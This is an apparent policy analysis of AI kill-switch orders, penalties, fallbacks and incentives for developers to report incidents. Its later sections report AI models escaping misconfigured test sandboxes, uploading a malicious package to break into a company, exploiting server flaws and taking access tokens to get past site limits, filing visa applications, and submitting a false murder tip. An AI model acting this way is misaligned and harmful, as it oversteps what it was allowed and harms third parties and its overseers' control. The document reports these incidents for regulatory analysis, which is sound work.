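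Agents make switching harder. Stopping a chatbot leaves its user without an answer, but stopping an agent while it moves a hospital's records from one database to another may leave both databases incomplete. A replacement would need the same permissions and an accurate log of what the first agent had finished. Companies have also cut or retrained staff because they expected agents to do certain work, so they may not be able to give that work back to people within a week.

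Some customers don't know which model they depend on. A law firm that buys drafting software may never have heard of the model behind it, and so can't arrange a backup. Before ordering a stop, officials would want to know which hospitals and utilities it would affect, but even the developer may know only the software companies that buy from it directly.

Frontier models run largely on computers belonging to a few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Switching models might not help a customer if an order applied to the cloud company that hosts both models. Rivals might also lack the computing power to serve a suspended developer's customers. Suppose the suspended developer handled 40 per cent of all demand, and its rivals handled the other 60 per cent and could take on a tenth more work. The rivals could absorb only 6 of the missing 40 percentage points, so most of the developer's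 customers would have to wait, even if their software could switch easily.

The studies of Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT are too old to establish how much disruption suddenly stopping a widely used model would cause now, and nobody appears to have measured this. Officials would have to guess, and a developer would have a strong incentive to give them a high estimate.

### Attachment to a model

People can also become attached to a model for reasons unrelated to work. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model, from ChatGPT. Thousands of users protested. Some complained that GPT-5 wrote worse or had disrupted their work, while others said they had lost a friend or the only listener they trusted. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and the company did so within a week. He later said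 that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake.

No government was involved in Altman's decision, and users had been offered a newer model that did better on most tests. He still reversed it almost immediately, although he had commercial reasons to stand by it. A stop order might leave users with something worse, and they could blame elected officials for it. A minister facing the same anger would also have to worry about an election.

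Users' attachment to a model is an especially awkward obstacle to withdrawing it, because the same trait can make the model both popular and harmful. The users most at risk may also be the ones who object most strongly to losing it. GPT-4o, for example, was warm and tended to agree with its users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made it flatter people excessively, and families later sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions and suicide.

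OpenAI eventually removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and said that only about 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day. Users protested again, but this time the company did not give in. Six months of overlap had let nearly everyone move to newer models. Users' attachment to a system may therefore delay its withdrawal more than prevent it, provided the danger is mild enough for officials to wait.

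### Penalties compared with sales

A developer might also doubt the threat because the penalty for disobeying looks small next to the revenue at stake. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act would cap the penalty for defying a stop order at $20 million a day. If an order halted all of Anthropic's sales, the company would bring in about nine times the maximum penalty by defying it. The maximum penalty would exceed the revenue lost by obeying only if the order affected less than 11 per cent of sales.

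A developer would lose less than its full revenue because a model that isn't running needs less computing power, although a developer that has reserved computers for years ahead must still pay for many of them. Even if a stop cost Anthropic only a quarter of the lost revenue, it would lose $46 million a day, more than twice the maximum penalty.

The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover is larger. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, it would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of worldwide sales. But the Commission's order would apply only in Europe, and if Europe brought in a fifth of the revenue, the fine would equal 55 days of sales there. On these figures alone, a developer that expected to be out of the European market for longer than that would do better to refuse the order and pay the fine.

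The fine is less of a threat to a fast-growing developer, because the Act bases the maximum on turnover in the preceding financial year. If the developer's sales have grown tenfold since then, the 3 per cent limit equals about one day of its current worldwide sales.

Civil penalties are probably the least important way to enforce an order against an American developer. The Attorney General could also sue, even when a violation is "about to occur", according to the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives. If a judge then ordered the developer to comply, further disobedience would be contempt of court. Judges can punish contempt with daily fines that rise until the company obeys, and in serious cases they can jail the people responsible.

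Export-control law was even harsher in June. Amodei could not have treated its penalties as a business expense, because anyone who wilfully breaks the law can go to prison for up to 20 years, and the Commerce Department can ban a company from exporting anything the rules cover.

Other companies also help to enforce orders. A cloud provider, a payment company or a large customer has little reason to risk prosecution for a developer. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores in January 2025 without anyone suing them. If a developer keeps its weights on another company's computers, that company might obey the order before the developer does.

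An American developer would therefore almost certainly obey an order that courts had upheld, whatever the daily penalty. It is less certain that officials would issue the order at all. Raising the maximum penalty from $20 million to $200 million a day would make defiance unprofitable for Anthropic, but it wouldn't reassure officials who are afraid of disrupting hospitals. The EU has more to gain from heavier fines, because the Commission can't directly cut off access to a model.

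### Making a stop easier to bear

Officials would hesitate less to stop a system if doing so hurt users less. A modest increase in the chance that the dominant developer assigns to a stop would be enough to deter it. In the table, the developer puts that chance at 5%. If it put the chance above about 13.3%, the expected sanction would exceed $200 million, the value of the breach in earlier examples.

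The quickest remedy is to move customers to an earlier model from the same developer, a measure the Kill Switch Act lists. Customers keep most of the service and can usually keep their contracts and connections, but they also keep paying the developer, so S falls. Suppose a fallback raises q for the dominant developer from 0.05 to 0.5 and reduces S from $5 billion to $1.5 billion. The expected sanction rises from $75 million to $225 million. If q rose only to 0.15, the expected sanction would be $67.5 million, slightly less than without the fallback, and the threat would be slightly weaker.

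Officials would also need an earlier version of the system to fall back on. Developers retire old models to free computers for new ones, so a law would have to make them keep one earlier version ready to run, at some expense. That version would also have to be safer than the suspended one. It probably would be if the fault were a new hacking ability, but if the developer had falsified its safety tests for years, officials would have no reason to trust its older models either.

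Moving customers to a rival avoids both problems and can strengthen deterrence more. Portability, meaning the ability to switch suppliers without rebuilding everything, reduces the harm to users, so q rises. It may also raise S, because customers who leave during a stop may never come back. If q rose to 0.3 and S to $6 billion, the dominant developer's expected sanction would be $540 million, more than seven times the original figure. But portability requires spare capacity, and a customer's backup may share the fault, since the same jailbreaks sometimes work on rival models.

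After the June order, lawyers began telling companies to prepare for another. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* advises law firms not to rely on a single tool or model for anything critical. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (HSF Kramer, 2026) recommends reviewing suppliers' contracts and making contingency plans. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests having a second system that can take over immediately. Baker McKenzie also favours spreading work across several models, but warns that this could be costly and inefficient.

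Many companies will decide that a tested backup isn't worth the money. Suppose a company expects a sudden stop every five years and would lose $300,000 each time, an average of $60,000 a year. If keeping a tested backup costs $100,000 a year, the company saves money by going without one. Its backup would also benefit everyone else, because a regulator that can act without causing chaos is more likely to keep developers honest, but no single customer has a reason to pay for that wider benefit.

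Legislators could therefore require backups where a failure would hurt the public most. The EU already requires banks and insurers to have plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. Similar duties for hospitals, power companies and emergency services would apply to a small share of AI customers but address much of officials' reluctance to suspend a system. The Kill Switch Act places duties only on developers, so it would not require operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for a suspension.

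Washington would also find it easier to issue an order that did not cut off Americans. In June, Anthropic cut them off only because it could not tell which users were foreigners. It has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect information on users' citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer reports. With that information, Anthropic could obey a similar order without disconnecting its American customers, though users in Canada would still lose access.

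Officials could also stop a model in phases. They might first bar new customers, then end uses that people can easily do without, and give hospitals and utilities a later deadline for switching. South Korea's halt to DeepSeek downloads resembled the first phase, since existing users kept the app. A freeze on new customers can still be expensive for the developer, even if existing customers lose nothing. A developer with sales of $10 billion a quarter, growing by 40 per cent each quarter, could forgo up to $4 billion if a freeze kept sales flat for a quarter. The loss would be smaller if much of the growth came from existing customers using the model more.

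A phased stop suits misconduct that is serious but not immediately dangerous, such as skipping promised tests. It would be reckless if a model were helping attackers break into power stations, because the harm would continue through every phase. A long timetable also gives the developer time to lobby for delay. President Trump postponed the TikTok ban in a series of orders, none of which looked like a decision to abandon the law. Legislators could make each phase begin automatically unless officials published reasons for blocking it, which a court could review.

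Untested backup plans may fail when they are needed. An authority could require each critical service to run without its main model for one day a year, on a date the service chooses, and to report what went wrong. Officials could then estimate how disruptive a stop would be without relying on the developer's own estimate. Developers would also learn whether a stop was feasible, and one that had seen hospitals manage without its model would have less reason to assume that officials would never stop it. The drills would not test whether rivals could serve all of a developer's customers at once for a month, because only a few customers would switch on any given day.

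## Would the threat make developers hide problems?

The examples so far used a fixed value for p, the chance that an authority detects misconduct. For frontier AI, p depends largely on what developers choose to look for and report. Outsiders sometimes find a flaw first, as Amazon's researchers did before the June 2026 order, but few people outside a company can see what its models do in internal tests. If fear of a stop order makes developers report less, p falls and the threat deters less misconduct.

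### When reporting pays

Governments often encourage offenders to come forward by punishing them less if they do. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much less the punishment has to be. An offender who reports pays a certain sanction r. One who stays silent pays a larger sanction s, but only if the authority finds out, which has probability p. The offender reports if

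r ≤ p × s

Suppose a developer finds a serious flaw in a model that people already use. If it hides the flaw, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone discovers it and the developer loses $1 billion. Hiding it therefore has an expected cost of $200 million. The developer would report the flaw if the resulting suspension cost $150 million, but hide it if the suspension cost $500 million.

If officials treat a reported flaw the same as one they discover themselves, the developer always does better by hiding it. In this example, officials would have to reduce the sanction by at least 80 per cent to get the developer to report. The reduction needed is (1 − p) × s, where p is the chance of detection and s is the full sanction, so it must be largest for the problems that are hardest to detect.

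Deterrence weakens if the penalty for a self-reported breach is too low. Suppose a breach is worth $170 million to the developer and its expected penalty is $200 million. The developer has no financial reason to commit it, unless it can report the breach afterwards and lose only $150 million. Kaplow and Shavell propose setting the penalty for a reported breach (r) equal to the probability of detection times the penalty for an unreported one (p × s). The developer then expects to lose $200 million whether or not it reports, so the breach is no more attractive than before, and the authority saves the cost of finding it.

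A suspension is harder to adjust like this than a fine. Suppose a dangerous model takes ten days to repair and each day of suspension costs the developer $50 million. The developer loses $500 million however candid it was, because officials can't leave the model running as a reward for honesty.

### The incentive not to look

The threat of a costly suspension can discourage a developer from looking for flaws it would have to report. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a deployed model has a serious flaw, and a $2 million test would reveal it. If the developer skips the test, its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $20 million. If it runs the test and reports what it finds, and a suspension would cost it $500 million, its expected cost is $52 million including the test, so it skips the test. If a suspension would cost $150 million, the expected cost of testing and reporting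 falls to $17 million, so the developer runs the test.

Punishing concealment more heavily than ignorance can make this worse. If the developer would lose only $500 million over a flaw it didn't know about, skipping the test would cost it $10 million on average, so it would no longer test even under the milder suspension.

These figures leave out the best reason to test, which is to find flaws before release, when they are cheaper to fix. Fear of suspension or withdrawal is more likely to discourage optional tests of models already in use, or searches through old records.

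The threat could also discourage cooperation with government evaluators. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, if their disclosures can lead to enforcement. The June order gave them some reason to worry, because it was issued even though Fable 5 had reportedly passed the government's tests. But Amazon's finding prompted the order, and nothing public suggests that officials used anything Anthropic had told CAISI.

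### What Anthropic found when it looked

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic halted its own hacking tests and began reviewing their records. Fortune (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which a model had reached the open internet. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found a fourth, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

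The models believed they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside parties installed it, and the model used it to get into a security company's systems, SecurityWeek reports.

Anthropic apparently didn't look for these incidents until a rival's disclosure prompted it to, and nobody has shown that it hid them. Failing to look for incidents is a different problem from hiding them, and leniency for reporting wouldn't solve it.

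The searches are also evidence against the strongest version of the worry. Officials had forced two of Anthropic's models out of service only six weeks earlier, yet the company looked for more problems and published what it found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also disclosed this gap, raised its published estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said other, similar problems were now more likely. However, no official had threatened to suspend a model over a failed test or a missing filter, so these disclosures may have seemed fairly safe.

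### The October report

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described more unintended actions by its models on real websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, in most of them a model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code, and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and queried the map's server directly, reaching data that the government charges for. Other models submitted real forms.

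A State Department official said one test model filed 19 visa applications in August and another in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them.

A false tip to the Philadelphia police was the incident that drew the most attention. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to make up and perform example tasks on random webpages, wrote on a page about an unsolved murder that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

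The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and took another nine days to tell the police, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable.

The police then announced the incident before Anthropic published its report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Once a developer tells a victim about an incident, it can't control what happens next, which gives it another reason not to report.

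Anthropic had also briefed the White House. Officials there responded that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. They called this a duty, but UA.News says they named no penalty and no way of checking compliance. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

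OpenAI's record is more mixed. In September it disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*), and it also told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI may have thought it had no duty to report it, because the EU's definition of a serious incident fits attacks of this kind badly.

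### Deadlines and what they cover

In July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with SB 53, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* says New York and Illinois have similar laws.

| Rule | Deadline | What developers must report |
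|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Mostly incidents that have already hurt someone |
| EU AI Act (in force) | "Without undue delay" | Serious incidents |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | 15 days after the company becomes aware | Covered incidents outside structured testing |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (proposed) | 72 hours | Four kinds of incident, three of them even without harm |
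| California panel (proposed) | 48 hours for critical incidents | A wider range than SB 53 |

An analysis for the California State Assembly gives the SB 53 deadlines. A company that reported an incident nine days after finding it would meet a 15-day limit but miss a 48-hour one. If the clock starts when the developer becomes aware, neither limit would cover the 72 days in which Anthropic didn't know about the false tip. A shorter deadline could even give developers slightly more reason to stay unaware of incidents.

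The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Three of SB 53's four categories require physical harm, so an agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company will often fall outside the law. The false tip would almost certainly not have qualified. When an incident qualifies, the developer only has to report the date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description.

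The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring California's developers to report observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, even if no one was harmed. Because these events are observable, a developer would have less room to persuade itself that nothing reportable had happened. The institute would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so a company that never checked its records would be breaking the law.

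### Leniency for those who report

Under the Kill Switch Act, disclosing a violation can reduce a company's fine, but leniency is needed more for shutdowns. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives no credit for disclosure when the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether to order a shutdown. A company that reports a covered incident also supplies the finding the Secretary needs for the order.

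The penalty for failing to report is too small to make up for this. In the earlier example, a developer facing a $500 million suspension would report the flaw only if getting caught hiding it cost $2.5 billion, which would require adding a $1.5 billion penalty to the original loss. At the bill's maximum of $2 million a day, the penalty would take 750 days to reach that amount.

The bill exempts reports from public-records requests, and California's SB 53 does the same for reports made under it. Reporting therefore does less damage to a developer's reputation, while the sanctions stay the same. The exemption also keeps customers and rival developers from learning about the fault. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the AI Office go further and treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good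 faith.

Aviation has the best-known protection for people who report safety problems. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected confidential safety reports from them since 1976. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, but not if it involved a crime or an accident. Denmark gave its air traffic controllers similar protection in 2001, and their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. This is strong evidence that protection increases reporting. It is harder to establish whether protection prevents accidents, because flying was becoming safer for many other reasons.

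The Environmental Protection Agency has offered companies a comparable deal since 1995. It waives most of the fine for violations that a company finds, promptly discloses and corrects, but can still take back whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they received immunity from prosecution. Their later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants that reported their own violations later improved their compliance.

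These results fit Kaplow and Shavell's theory, in which leniency works only if silence is risky. But the companies chose to take part, so those that came forward may have been the better-managed ones. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported under the policy were typically minor, and more likely to involve paperwork than those the agency found itself. An AI scheme could fail in the same way, collecting hundreds of false tips and reports of paperwork errors while a developer hides a flaw that might make it lose its best model.

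A workable version for AI would exclude deliberate misconduct, as aviation's does. Officials could promise that a developer that reports a fault within 48 hours and helps to fix it will face no fine and only the mildest measure that removes the danger. If disabling one feature would remove the danger, at a cost of $150 million instead of $500 million for a full suspension, the developer in the example would report the fault. If only a full suspension would remove the danger, the developer would still have reason to hide the fault, and officials would need another way to discover it.

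### Information from other people

Employees are one such source. Suppose ten people at the company know about the flaw and each has a 5 per cent chance of telling the authorities, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them tells is about 40 per cent. Combined with the original 20 per cent chance of discovery, this raises p to about 52 per cent. Concealment now costs the developer about $520 million on average, so the developer reports the flaw even if that leads to a suspension costing $500 million.

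Colleagues rarely decide independently, though. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian, yet California's regulator learned of it from another agency. SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who report certain risks, and California's panel would extend this to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. Protection from dismissal may not be enough for an employee who took part in the misconduct. Angelucci and Han observe that leniency schemes for companies often also shield the employees involved, but that schemes for employees who come forward on their own are rare.

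Users can also report what they see. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the British government-backed Loss of Control Observatory has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 from posts on X. The observatory thinks this is an undercount, and its method can't detect what models do inside a developer's own tests.

Evaluators with their own access to models could find flaws that developers hide. The Atlantic Council wants thresholds for reviewing a model that don't depend on what companies volunteer. According to UA.News, California's panel would give licensed verifiers enough access to test models throughout development, and the verifiers would send regulators unredacted findings. If such access raised the chance of discovery (p) from 20 to 60 per cent, hiding the flaw would cost the developer $600 million on average.

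Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but it commissioned that investigation itself. A developer might be slower to invite an evaluator whose findings could lead a regulator to take its model off the market, so access would have to be compulsory. The law would also have to require developers to keep transcripts, and evaluators would need computing power to analyze them, since no team of people can read 481 million transcripts.
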